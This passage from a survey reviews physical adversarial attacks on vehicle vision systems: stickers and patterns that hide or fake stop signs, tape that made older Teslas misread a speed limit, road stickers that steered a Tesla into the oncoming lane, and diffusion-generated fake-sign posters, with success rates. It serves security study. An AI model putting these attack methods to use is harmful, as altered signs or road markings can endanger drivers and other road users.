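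The October test used the same signs and footage and changed only the model, so it was in effect a transfer test, and the patterns failed it. It could not show how well patterns made specifically for detectors would work. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this and claimed only that nobody had yet produced evidence of a physical object that fools a detector.

### Patterns made for detectors

By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) had themselves produced patterns that fooled a detector in video from a moving camera. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* took frames from videos filmed while approaching stop signs and searched for a pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score across all of them. When they inserted the patterns into the video digitally, the detector missed nearly every sign.

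Two of their three patterns had little effect when printed and fixed to a real sign. The detector found the sign with one of these patterns in 65 per cent of frames and an ordinary sign nearby in 58 per cent. It found the sign with the third, much more extreme pattern in 37 per cent of frames and the ordinary sign in 74 per cent. The third pattern worked best in front of trees, where the contrast was poor. The detector found the sign in 48 of 51 frames when it was at close range against the sky. Patterns limited to a small part of the sign worked only occasionally, even on edited images.

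The sticker team had more success with small areas. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) described a first demonstration against YOLO v2, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) gave the method and frame counts. YOLO v2 divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 1,805 in all. A sign stays hidden only if none of these boxes passes the detection threshold as a stop sign. The researchers therefore replaced the classifier's error in their formula with the highest stop-sign probability in any box, and minimised that.

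The first patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image, so the researchers placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, which made the patterns smoother. These worked from farther away, consistent with the loss of fine detail in the 2016 print test.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) adapted expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN, again using the target's weights. They changed only the red part of the stop sign so that people could still read the white lettering. They set up printed signs beside a real one in a car park and drove towards them from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 miles per hour. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It recognised a sign designed to be detected as a person as a stop sign in 1 of 405 frames, and it recognised the other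 two designs in none of their 445 and 367 frames. This is strong evidence that an attacker who has a detector's weights can make a fixed pattern that keeps it from recognising a sign throughout a low-speed approach.

### How much carried over to other detectors

All of these attacks used the target model's weights. Several teams then tested the same signs on detectors they had not used to design them. Eykholt and colleagues ran their YOLO v2 videos through Faster R-CNN. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each detector missed the stop sign, in videos that began 30 feet away.

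| Altered sign | YOLO v2, weights used | Faster R-CNN, weights not used |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5 | 40.2 |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0 | 58.9 |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5 | 18.9 |

Indoors, the poster was no less effective on the second detector. Outdoors, it lost almost half its effect and the stickers lost about 70 per cent. Even these figures may overstate the attack's success, because Eykholt and colleagues did not report how often the detector missed an unaltered sign. By default, their copy of Faster R-CNN reported only detections with a confidence of at least 80 per cent, so it may have missed some ordinary signs too.

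The frame counts are also less impressive than the early publicity suggested. *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), a blog post from December 2017, reported that both detectors detected the stickered sign only from 3 or 4 feet away. In the later outdoor test, Faster R-CNN detected it in four frames out of five.

Chen and colleagues tested their 15 indoor photographs of each sign on seven other detectors, and counted the attack as failed if the detector reported a stop sign with at least 30 per cent confidence. In 105 tests of each design, the person design hid the sign 45 times, the sports-ball design 30 times and the third design, which had no chosen label, only 3 times. The third design had hidden the sign in every frame of the drive from the detector used to create it, so success against that detector was again a poor guide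 to success against others.

Similarity between the models also did not reliably predict whether a design would fool another detector. Two of the designs easily fooled a detector that combined Faster R-CNN with a related Inception network. But a different type of detector that used the same Inception-v2 network as the original target found the sign in most of the photographs.

The pattern that Lu, Sibai and Fabry had made for Faster R-CNN also worked to some extent against YOLO. Their counts for the extreme design add up to 105 frames out of 209 in which YOLO detected the sign, and 78 in which Faster R-CNN did. They had no YOLO results for an ordinary sign for comparison. In their statistical analysis of digital and printed signs, the choice of detector predicted success better than distance did.

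Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) reported the highest transfer figures in *Seeing isn't Believing*. To hide a stop sign, they altered it so that both the detector's inner layers and its final output responded differently than they would to an ordinary sign. They also optimised the pattern against backgrounds where such signs usually stand. With access to the target's weights, their attacks succeeded outdoors over 60 per cent of the time on YOLO v3 and over 78 per cent on Faster R-CNN, at distances of 1 to 25 metres. Transferred to three other detectors, the attacks succeeded up to 90 per cent of the time indoors and 72 per cent outdoors. These are best cases, and Zhao and colleagues described their tests without the weights as preliminary.

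In October 2019, *Making an Invisibility Cloak* still stated that, to its authors' knowledge, no paper had conclusively shown that attacks transfer between detectors or measured how reliably they do. That judgment seems too strict for the indoor poster but fair for outdoor use.

Lu and colleagues were therefore right about the patterns that existed when they wrote in July and October. Their opponents showed that camera movement gave no lasting protection against an attacker who has the model's weights and designs the pattern for a range of views. The results for attackers without the weights were closer to Lu and colleagues' position. Some patterns transferred to other models, but outdoors the success rates were usually much lower, and the attacker could not reliably predict which patterns would work.

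Nobody in the dispute tested a complete driving system, and researchers did not retest these stickers on commercially available cars until 2025. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) notes that the detectors were general-purpose models that happened to include a stop-sign class. Chen and colleagues conceded that a safety-critical system would probably not use such a detector.

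*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether an attacker would bother with such stickers. They are conspicuous, and putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down takes much less skill. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs even without an attack.

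## Tape and road stickers against production cars, 2019–2020

Researchers in the dispute over stop signs ran the vision models on their own computers. Two security laboratories then tested altered objects on production cars. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes how stickers on the road led a Tesla into the oncoming lane. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how tape on a speed limit sign made an older Tesla speed up. ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems, which help with steering or speed but leave a human driver in charge.

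### From a webcam to a strip of tape

Researchers at McAfee, a security software company, began by reproducing published attacks, including the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. They built their own traffic-sign classifier, connected it to a webcam and designed stickers that made it label a stop sign as an "Added Lane" sign. The classifier still recognised the sign when they covered part of it or put stickers in random places, so fooling this classifier depended on the particular arrangement of stickers.

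The researchers then switched to speed limit signs, because cars at the time did not brake for stop signs by themselves, but some read speed limits using a camera from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems. In webcam tests, stickers made a 35 mph sign read as 45. One of these attacks also fooled three well-known networks, Inception v3, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, though the report gives no success rates for them.

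The next test used two Teslas from 2016, a Model S and a Model X, whose Mobileye cameras ran on the EyeQ3 chip. The researchers did not have the weights of Mobileye's model, but they could see the speed limit it read on the car's display. With the stickers on the sign, the car displayed 85 instead of 35. McAfee reports that this worked almost immediately and was highly reproducible. The researchers then reduced the number of stickers from four to see when the attack would fail. With only one short strip of black electrical tape on the first digit, the car still displayed 85.

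The tape result suggests a simpler explanation than transfer for the four-sticker test. The Mobileye camera may have misread an altered digit, with no connection to the weakness the researchers had found in their own webcam classifier. That classifier had needed four stickers in specific places, and the published examples turned the 35 into a 45. The camera needed only one piece of tape, which made the 3 look more like an 8. Putting the same tape elsewhere on the sign would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but the report describes no such control on the cars.

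### What the car did with the wrong speed limit

The researchers learned from an owners' forum and Tesla's release notes that the car's cruise control could adopt the speed limit the camera had read. In their demonstration, the car rolled slowly past the altered sign and displayed 85. The driver then double-tapped the cruise control lever, and the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. Beene (2020) reported in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* that the attack worked only if the driver passed the sign and switched on the feature in a particular order.

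The car kept the wrong speed limit after its camera misread the sign, so a later command from the driver could make it accelerate based on that mistake. In the simulated stop-sign tests by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the car had many chances to detect the sign before it had to brake.

The 50 mph in MIT Technology Review's headline, *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, is the difference between the two speed limits. In McAfee's demonstration, the driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph. According to Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, the published video ends with the car at 50 mph. Stumpf also points out that the cruise control responded to vehicles ahead, so the tape could not make the car drive into stopped traffic.

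The main report gives no number of trials and no failure rate, although McAfee published a separate list of its tests. According to the report, the cruise control engaged every time the camera had misread the sign, but an overall success rate would also have to include the times the camera read the sign correctly. The results are good evidence that these two cars could misread the sign and that the mistake could affect their speed, but they do not show how often this would happen on ordinary roads.

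### Older and newer cameras

Tesla used the EyeQ3 camera from September 2014 to October 2016. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas could be vulnerable to the tape. Other manufacturers, including Audi, Mazda and Nissan, also used the chip, and Stumpf put the total at up to 5.7 million vehicles. Nobody appeared to have tried the tape on the other makes. A car that only displays the speed limit would not accelerate even if its camera misread the sign.

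McAfee's researchers also tried the attack on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, and the attack failed, though they called this testing very limited. The result suggests that Mobileye had improved its sign reading, but it does not show that the new camera would resist a pattern developed specifically for it. Newer Teslas were also unaffected, but because they no longer used Mobileye cameras and, in early 2020, did not appear to read speed limit signs at all. A 2025 study of several car models offers a more systematic comparison.

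McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in autumn 2019. Mobileye replied that newer versions of its camera dealt with it. Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review. Owners of cars with the older camera could not upgrade to the newer hardware.

### Stickers that a Tesla followed as a lane line

Keen Security Lab tested a newer car, a Tesla Model S with version 2.5 hardware and version 2018.6.1 software for Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The researchers had already found a way to break into the Autopilot computer. With full control of it, they located where the software passed camera images to the neural network and where the network's output appeared, so they could substitute their own images and read the results.

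They also found a description of the network's layers, but they could not compute gradients through it because Tesla had converted the calculations to 8-bit integers and compiled some layers in a private format. The researchers therefore treated the network as a black box and used particle swarm optimisation, a search method that doesn't need gradients. It starts with a group of random patterns, 50 in one test, and scores each one using the car's network. Each pattern is then adjusted towards both its own best earlier version and the best version any pattern has reached, and the cycle repeats.

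They first used this method on the automatic wipers, which used a camera to detect rain. Small changes to an image file raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82, and a score of about 0.25 counted as a success. They couldn't reproduce such fine changes in front of the car, so they showed patterns on a television and used the car's response to improve them. Scattered black and white pixels had little effect, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them, but a coarser texture turned on the wipers.

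In the lane tests, the researchers first tried to hide a real lane line. Patches around the line made it disappear from the car's display, but even the smallest change that worked was so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice it. They concluded that it would be difficult to hide a lane line from a moving Tesla with unobtrusive marks. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

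The same ability to recognise incomplete lines could help an attack that makes a false lane line appear. When the researchers added three small squares to an image file, the network detected a lane line with high confidence. They then put small stickers on the road at an intersection and drove across it using Autosteer, the feature that keeps the car in its lane. The car followed the stickers as if they continued a lane line and entered the oncoming lane. The researchers did not report how many attempts they made.

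Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, developed the lane attack further on a Tesla Model S. The team included Keen Security Lab researchers and used the same hardware and software versions. To find markings that people would overlook but the network would detect, they gave each candidate x a score:

S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_marking(x)

V_lane is the sum of the network's confidence over all the pixels of the false lane line, and V_marking is the sum of the brightness the marking adds to the pixels it covers. Doubling the added brightness therefore halves the marking's score unless the false line also becomes stronger. The researchers described each marking by its size and position on the road and calculated how it would look to the camera, so they could reproduce the best result with real stickers.

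Jing and colleagues' search found effective markings in all five camera images they tried, with the highest scores on clean ground. They also tested real stickers, recording 60 frames as the car approached from 15 metres to 3 metres, and the network detected false lines in both bright and dark conditions. In the one full drive they describe, the car moved 5.1 metres off course and continued in the oncoming lane at an average speed above 40 kilometres per hour, with no human input. This is strong evidence that the false line could control the steering, but one described drive gives almost no information about the success rate.

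### A car of one's own to experiment on

McAfee's researchers needed little more access than any owner of the car has. They could see which speed limit the car displayed, but had no score to show when an arrangement of stickers had almost worked. Their first try on the car was nearly a no-access attack, because they had developed the stickers on another classifier. They arrived at the strip of tape, however, through repeated tests on the target.

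Keen Security Lab had much more information. Each query returned a map of where the network detected lane lines, so the search could distinguish a faint false line from a strong one. The researchers had to break into the car's computer to get this map, which an ordinary owner cannot see. They still had less than white-box access, because they couldn't compute gradients.

Neither Tencent Keen Security Lab nor McAfee needed to break into the car it would attack. Keen Lab says this about its wiper and lane-sticker attacks. But both reports on the lane attack describe a single test vehicle, so neither shows that a pattern developed on one car works on another of the same model. McAfee's tape fooled the cameras in two Tesla models, which is some evidence that a mark can work on different cars with the same camera.

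Access to a particular car or software version also becomes outdated. The tape that worked on 2016 cars failed on the 2020 car, and a software update could likewise change how a car responds to road stickers. Jing and colleagues used the same software version as the 2019 report, so their results do not show whether the stickers work on later versions.

The attacks in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) are closer to no-access attacks. In most of them, researchers at Harman, a car electronics supplier, made signs to fool one classifier and then tested them on others. They confirmed the effect by driving past signs in a real car with a commercial sign-reading system. This is more direct evidence of transfer than the tape test, though it covers only how the system read the signs and not how the car drove.

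### How the companies replied

Tesla said the lane stickers were not a real-world concern, because a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. It objected to the wiper test because the researchers had put a television in front of the windscreen. Tencent Keen Security Lab published both replies. When Jing and colleagues later sent Tesla their results, the company confirmed that the stickers could change how the car behaved, repeated that drivers must pay attention and mentioned no plan for a fix. It had already fixed the software flaw that let the researchers break into the Autopilot computer.

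In its reply, Tesla addressed whether a driver can prevent an accident and did not dispute that the car followed a false lane line. Its reply is less convincing if the driver cannot react in time. Jing and colleagues calculated that the car would take 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres off course, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds drivers typically need to react to something unexpected.

That calculation probably overstates the speed of the swerve. To move 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, a car that starts parallel to the road would need a sideways acceleration of at least 12 metres per second squared, which is greater than the acceleration due to gravity and more than ordinary road tyres can usually provide. An attentive driver may therefore have had more time to react than the paper suggests, although a car can hit oncoming traffic before it has moved the full distance. Nobody measured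 how drivers responded to the stickers.

Mobileye disputed that the altered speed limit sign was an adversarial attack, because the stickers could also confuse a human eye. Gizmodo objected that this might be true of the larger stickers but not necessarily of the tape, since McAfee had reported that many people did not notice it. But people who don't notice the tape could still misread 35 as 85, so McAfee's report doesn't show whether the tape confuses people. A test in which drivers read the sign aloud from a moving car would have been better evidence. Even drivers who misread the digit would have good reason to doubt an 85 mph limit on most American roads.

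Mobileye also said it had designed the system to assist human drivers, and that autonomous vehicles would check camera readings against other data, such as maps. A map showing a limit of 35 could expose the mistake. That safeguard was for future vehicles, but the cars McAfee tested could already use the camera's reading to set their speed. Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's research group, thought it unlikely that anyone would use the attack before fully autonomous vehicles arrived.

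## Four car models tested against altered traffic signs, 2025

McAfee and Keen Security Lab refined their attacks on the cars they wanted to fool, but most published sign attacks come from university groups that made their patterns on public detectors. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such patterns also fool cars on sale. They tried three attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, and nearly every altered sign failed. While looking for the reason, they found that cars commonly keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, which makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to make a car detect one that isn't there.

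### Thirty combinations of sign and car

The researchers concentrated on hiding attacks. They found three published designs that had at least partly fooled a detector other than the one used to make them, and expected these to have the best chance against a commercial system. Two were stop-sign attacks, Robust Physical Perturbations by Eykholt and colleagues and Seeing isn't Believing by Zhao and colleagues. The third was Fooling the Eyes, from 2022. The University of Maryland's *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system* shows it hiding a speed limit 40 sign from a brand-new vehicle.

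The researchers made each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered stop signs and six altered speed limit signs. Some of the cars read only one type of sign, so the four cars had five sign-reading functions between them. Testing each function against its six altered signs gave 30 combinations.

For each combination, the researchers drove past the sign three times at 5 miles per hour and watched the car's display. They counted the attack as a failure if the display showed the correct sign. They told the manufacturers the results but kept the cars anonymous by publishing a list of five models that includes one they did not test.

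In 28 of the 30 combinations, the altered sign had no effect on any drive. In the other two, both involving the same car's stop-sign function, the attack succeeded on all three drives. Overall, the attacks succeeded on 6.67 per cent of drives, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' transfer tests.

The 6.67 per cent is an average of 28 zeros and two perfect scores, so it doesn't describe the risk to any particular car. Three of the four cars resisted every attack. The fourth came from a leading brand, but Wang and colleagues judged one of its functions much more vulnerable than the public detectors used in research. An attacker who had not tested the signs on these cars could not have known which one would miss them. The results also make the earlier success with Fooling the Eyes weaker evidence about other cars, since that test used only one vehicle.

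### What three drives can show

Three drives are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination precisely. An attack that works half the time would fail all three drives one time in eight. At 95 per cent confidence, three failures rule out only success rates above about 63 per cent, and three successes rule out only rates below about 37 per cent. The two signs that worked on all three drives may therefore be less than fully reliable, and some of the others might have worked on a fourth or fifth drive.

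The 84 failed drives are much stronger evidence when taken together. If each of those combinations had worked one time in ten, and the drives were independent, the chance of 84 failures would be about 1 in 7,000. But repeated drives past one printed sign in one car are not fully independent, and four cars are a small sample of the models on the road. The test gives good evidence that these attacks do not work on cars in general, but only a rough idea of how many car models have a weakness like the fourth car's.

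Comparing 6.67 per cent with 51.6 per cent also mixes two units. The 51.6 per cent is the average of the transfer rates in the three original papers, which were 18.9, 46.1 and 89.8 per cent. The lowest is the share of frames in which Faster R-CNN missed Eykholt and colleagues' stickered stop sign outdoors. The 6.67 per cent is measured over whole drives, and a pattern that hides a sign in many frames can still fail over a whole drive.

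The attacks may also have failed because the researchers did not reproduce them perfectly. When Wang and colleagues prepared their 2023 simulation of stop-sign attacks, none of the designs they wanted came with source code, and the creators could not supply it. They reproduced at least one attack closely. Their version of Robust Physical Perturbations hid the sign in 61.0 per cent of frames, compared with 63.5 per cent for the original.

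The same study also found that a pattern can fail after a small change in the detector. Zhao and colleagues had supplied images of a stop sign they made to fool Faster R-CNN, but the sign succeeded in only 5.2 per cent of frames against another trained copy of Faster R-CNN. A car maker's private detector probably differs from an attacker's surrogate much more than these two copies differ from each other.

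### A car that remembers the sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were doing something the public detectors do not. To check, they showed a car a stop sign for one second, hid it and waited 60 seconds. The car still had the sign's type and location in memory. It kept them until it had finished reacting to the sign, normally by driving past it. The researchers call this spatial memorization.

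Ordinary trackers also retain detected objects, but the one Jia and colleagues studied dropped an object after two seconds without a detection. With spatial memorization, an attacker gains nothing by hiding the sign after the car has detected it, however long the sign stays hidden.

A car's memory of signs helps the attacker when the sign is false. If the car detects a poster as a stop sign for one second, from one distance, it can remember a stop sign after the detector no longer detects one. The Tesla that misread McAfee's taped sign also kept the wrong speed limit after passing it.

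Wang and colleagues describe spatial memorization as one possible major factor in the low success rate. It cannot explain every failure, because one of the four cars, C1, showed no such memory. At least four of the six altered signs must still have failed on C1, since only two combinations succeeded across all the cars. The researchers also could not see what the cars' detectors output in each frame, so they could not tell whether a car had detected an altered sign briefly and remembered it, or had recognised it all along because the pattern did not transfer.

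### Counting whole approaches instead of frames

Most studies of sign attacks report model-level success, the share of frames in which the detector makes the mistake the attacker intended. An attacker cares about system-level success, meaning whether the car as a whole misses a real sign or accepts a false one. Few research groups can buy several cars to measure this, so Wang and colleagues devised two formulas that estimate it from frame counts.

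Let d be the distance from which the detector can normally see the sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. During t the car travels a distance vt. The approach therefore contains

m = d / (vt)

memory segments, and the car has one chance to memorise the sign in each. Let fⱼ be the attack's success rate in segment j. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, because a single detection puts the sign into memory. If the segments are independent, the probability of this is the product

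f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one segment. It fails only if it fails in all of them, so its probability of success is

1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

Suppose a car's approach to a sign has two segments, and an attack never works in one and always works in the other. The attack's model-level success rate is 50 per cent, whether it hides a sign or makes a false one appear. At the system level, the success rate is 0 per cent for the hiding attack and 100 per cent for the appearing attack.

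The gap is almost as large when the attack is equally strong in every segment. With five segments at 50 per cent each, hiding succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1 per cent, and appearing with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues consider two to five segments realistic, because a sign is usually in view for at least two to five seconds and the cars could memorise it within one second.

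They also prove that if a hiding attack and an appearing attack have the same success rate in each segment, the appearing attack is never harder. The hiding attack must succeed in every segment, while the appearing attack must succeed in at least one, so the appearing attack is at least as likely to work.

Researchers usually measure success over fixed distance bands, such as every 5 metres, which do not line up with the memory segments. The final measures therefore treat each of n bands as containing m/n segments:

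SysHA = f₁^(m/n) · f₂^(m/n) · … · fₙ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) · (1 − f₂)^(m/n) · … · (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

HA stands for hiding attack and AA for appearing attack, and the f values are now the success rates in the n bands.

The results depend heavily on t, the time a car needs to memorise a sign, which outsiders know only roughly. Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack had success rates of 84.6, 56.6, 82.0, 99.2, 100 and 100 per cent in six distance bands from 0 to 30 metres against the detector it was made for. With these rates, SysHA at 30 miles per hour is about 0.1 per cent if t is 0.05 seconds, 50 per cent if it is half a second and 70 per cent if it is a full second. Because t is uncertain, Wang and colleagues average over 20 values from 0.05 to 1 second, and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

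Speed matters for the same reason. A sign visible from 30 metres stays in view for about 13 seconds at 5 miles per hour, but about 2 seconds at 30 miles per hour. If a car takes one second to memorise a sign, an attack with an 80 per cent chance of success in each one-second segment hides the sign on about 5 per cent of slow approaches and 64 per cent of fast ones. The slow drives in the four-car tests may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be at normal speeds.

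The formulas also assume that segments are independent, but a pattern that fails from 20 metres in poor light may well fail from 15 metres too. In the extreme case, an attack with a 50 per cent chance in each of five segments would succeed in all of them or none, so hiding and appearing attacks would both have a 50 per cent chance of success. The true gap between hiding and appearing is therefore probably smaller than 3.1 against 96.9 per cent. The share of fooled frames in a segment is also not quite the same as the chance that the car memorises nothing there. If a car accepts a sign only after several detections in a row, hiding a real sign would be easier, and making a false one appear would be harder, than the formulas predict.

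### Older attacks under the new measures

Wang and colleagues then printed the three hiding attacks as stop signs, filmed them outdoors and recalculated their success. The table gives average success in per cent, first on the detector each attack was made for and then on six others.

| Attack | Frames, own detector | SysHA, own detector | Frames, other detectors | SysHA, other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
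| Robust Physical Perturbations | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| Seeing isn't Believing | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| Fooling the Eyes | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

Even with full access to the detector, two of the three attacks would hide a stop sign from a car with this kind of memory on only about one approach in 15 or 20. On the other detectors, average success fell from 39.1 per cent of frames to 12.6 per cent of approaches. The latter figure is fairly close to the 6.67 per cent measured on real cars, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that memory explains much of the attacks' low success there. However, the calculation assumes speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and the cars passed the signs at 5, which weakens this evidence.

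Two of the attacks have a higher SysHA on unfamiliar detectors than on their own, because SysHA is a product across distance bands and one low value can make the whole score low. Fooling the Eyes hid the sign from its own detector in 74.5 per cent of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 3.1 per cent at 15 to 20 metres. An approaching car would very probably detect the sign at that closer range.

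The frame-by-frame success rates of Robust Physical Perturbations partly reflect the limited range of its target detector, YOLO v2. In the 2023 tests by Wang and colleagues, YOLO v2 never found an ordinary stop sign more than 20 metres away, so the pattern did not cause the attack's success rate of nearly 100 per cent beyond that distance. At 10 to 15 metres, the detector found the altered sign in 76.2 per cent of frames, slightly more often than the ordinary one, which it found in 71.3 per cent. The attack had the highest frame-by-frame success rate in the 2023 simulation, but much of that score came from distances at which YOLO v2 could not detect any stop sign.

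The new measures can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Zhao and colleagues had designed a hiding attack and an appearing attack. With full access, the hiding attack succeeds in 87.1 per cent of frames and the appearing attack in 29.1 per cent. At the system level, hiding falls to 45.1 per cent and appearing rises to 87.6 per cent. On unfamiliar detectors, the system-level figures are 12.4 per cent for hiding and 64.2 per cent for appearing.

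Some improvements to attacks matter much less by this standard. Zhao and colleagues had divided their appearing poster into one region that works from nearby and another that works from far away. When Wang and colleagues added this feature to Robust Physical Perturbations, it raised the share of fooled frames from 67.6 to 82.8 per cent. But SysAA was already 98.2 per cent without the feature, so it could rise by at most 1.8 percentage points.

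### Signs that are not there

The calculations suggest that appearing attacks are the greater worry for cars that remember signs. Ningfei Wang, the lead author, told UC Irvine (2025) that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". An attacker can also put the pattern on a poster or a vehicle, without touching a real sign. A false stop sign or a very low speed limit could make a car brake suddenly in fast traffic and risk being hit from behind.

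When the study came out, this argument was based mainly on the formulas, because the main tests on the four cars used hiding attacks. The university's announcement was less cautious, saying that stickers can confuse self-driving vehicles and mentioning Waymo's robotaxi service, although the researchers had tested consumer cars and most of the altered signs had failed on them.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) provided more direct evidence. Its method, DiffSign, makes patterns with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that turns random noise into a picture matching a written description. The description is of a traffic sign with its lettering or number replaced by something else, such as a ghost or a robot. DiffSign runs the resulting picture through the YOLO v5 detector and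 adjusts the generator's starting point until YOLO v5 detects the chosen sign with enough confidence. A second score keeps the picture close to the altered part of the description, so that the word "STOP" does not reappear.

The team printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and first tested them on public detectors. On a sunny day and from straight ahead, the stop-sign poster fooled YOLO v5 in 92 per cent of frames between 0 and 30 metres. It fooled six detectors not used to make it in 64 to 100 per cent of frames. In a separate comparison on edited images, Zhao and colleagues' older appearing attack succeeded in 98.6 per cent of cases on the detector it was made for, but in only 0.5 to 20.4 per cent on seven others. DiffSign succeeded in 82.2 per cent on its own detector and in 42 to 100 per cent on the other seven. Unlike most attacks described so far, it had no clear advantage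 on the model used to make it.

Ma and colleagues then drove two production vehicles from leading brands past the posters, ten times for each scenario. They placed the posters in front of the vehicle or to the side. An experimenter in the back seat watched whether the display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. After each drive, they moved the vehicle away and made sure the sign was no longer in its memory, so that one success could not affect the next drive. The attack succeeded on 97 per cent of drives.

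This result is far better than the 6.67 per cent in the hiding tests, and it fits the prediction that false signs are easier. But the two experiments differ in attack method and kind of sign as well as in goal, so comparing them can't show the effect of memory alone. Ma and colleagues tested only two commercial systems, and Ningfei Wang and Alfred Chen are authors of both studies, so a test by a separate group on other makes of car would be valuable.

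Mobileye objected that the tape could confuse people too, and the same objection applies to these posters because they keep much of a real sign's shape and colour. To check this, Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether pictures contained a real sign of the given type. For DiffSign pictures, 21 per cent thought so, compared with 90 per cent for genuine signs. When the researchers removed only the text from a stop sign's description, people recognised the result as a stop sign 19 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the detector. People appear to rely on the lettering much more than the detector does.

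Looking like a sign is not enough to fool the detector. When the team left out the step that rewards detection by YOLO v5, the pictures' success rate in simulation fell to 0.9 per cent for stop signs and 0.3 per cent for speed limits. The posters also stand out more than their description suggests, since only 41 per cent of participants thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life.

Pictures from text-to-image models had already fooled a production car without this optimisation. An earlier attack, which Ma and colleagues call NDD, used distorted stop signs generated from simple descriptions. Its designers chose 11 that public detectors had classified as stop signs with high confidence. Eight of the 11 prints made a Tesla Model 3 display a stop sign when shown to its windscreen camera. The effect was less stable when the distance changed, so the designers doubted that it posed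 an immediate threat to fast-moving cars.

Ma and colleagues ran ten simulated drives for each of several stop-sign attacks, with a complete driving system in control. The car stopped every time for the DiffSign picture but never for NDD or for Zhao and colleagues' attack. The system detected the older patterns only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. SysAA counts a detection in any segment as a success, so it can overstate how often a false sign changes the car's driving. For the two production vehicles, the researchers recorded only what appeared on the display, so it is unknown whether either would have braked.

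## Patterns that hide people and vehicles, seen through different cameras

A person who wears a pattern to hide from detection software may walk past dozens of cameras of different makes in a day. One of the best-known patterns is a colourful printed patch made at KU Leuven in Belgium in 2019. According to the World Economic Forum's *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (2019), it hid people who hung it around their necks from object-recognition software. Other groups later put similar patterns on clothing and whole vehicles. Most of them allowed for changes in angle, distance and lighting, but not for differences between cameras.

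### What the camera does to a printed pattern

Camera makers design the steps of the image signal processor for ordinary photographs, and each step can alter a pattern.

Each pixel on a typical sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. This works well where colours change gradually, but a texture that changes from one pixel to the next can come out in colours that aren't in the print.

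White balance multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate factors so that white paper looks white in any light. Cameras usually estimate these factors from the scene, so two cameras can record the same print in different hues.

Noise reduction averages neighbouring pixels that look alike. It can't reliably distinguish fine printed texture from sensor noise, so it removes some of both. Sharpening raises the contrast at edges, which can strengthen a weakened pattern or add light and dark fringes that the attacker did not plan for.

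The tone curve changes how far apart two brightness levels are. A common curve raises each brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2. This increases the difference between two dark inks at 0.05 and 0.25 from 0.20 to 0.28. It reduces the difference between two light inks at 0.80 and 1.00 from 0.20 to 0.10, so a pattern that relies on the contrast between them loses half of it.

The camera usually compresses the picture, and the detector's software shrinks it to a fixed size. Both steps remove fine detail. To make a patch that survives rescaling, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, grouped its pixels into clusters during optimisation, so that it consisted of larger shapes. The patch then worked better both in image files and in print.

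### One classifier behind four image processors

Phan and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the image processor changes. They used two processor chips, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali C71, and two simple software processors, one that only did demosaicing and one that also smoothed the picture. A ResNet-101 classifier labelled the output of all four.

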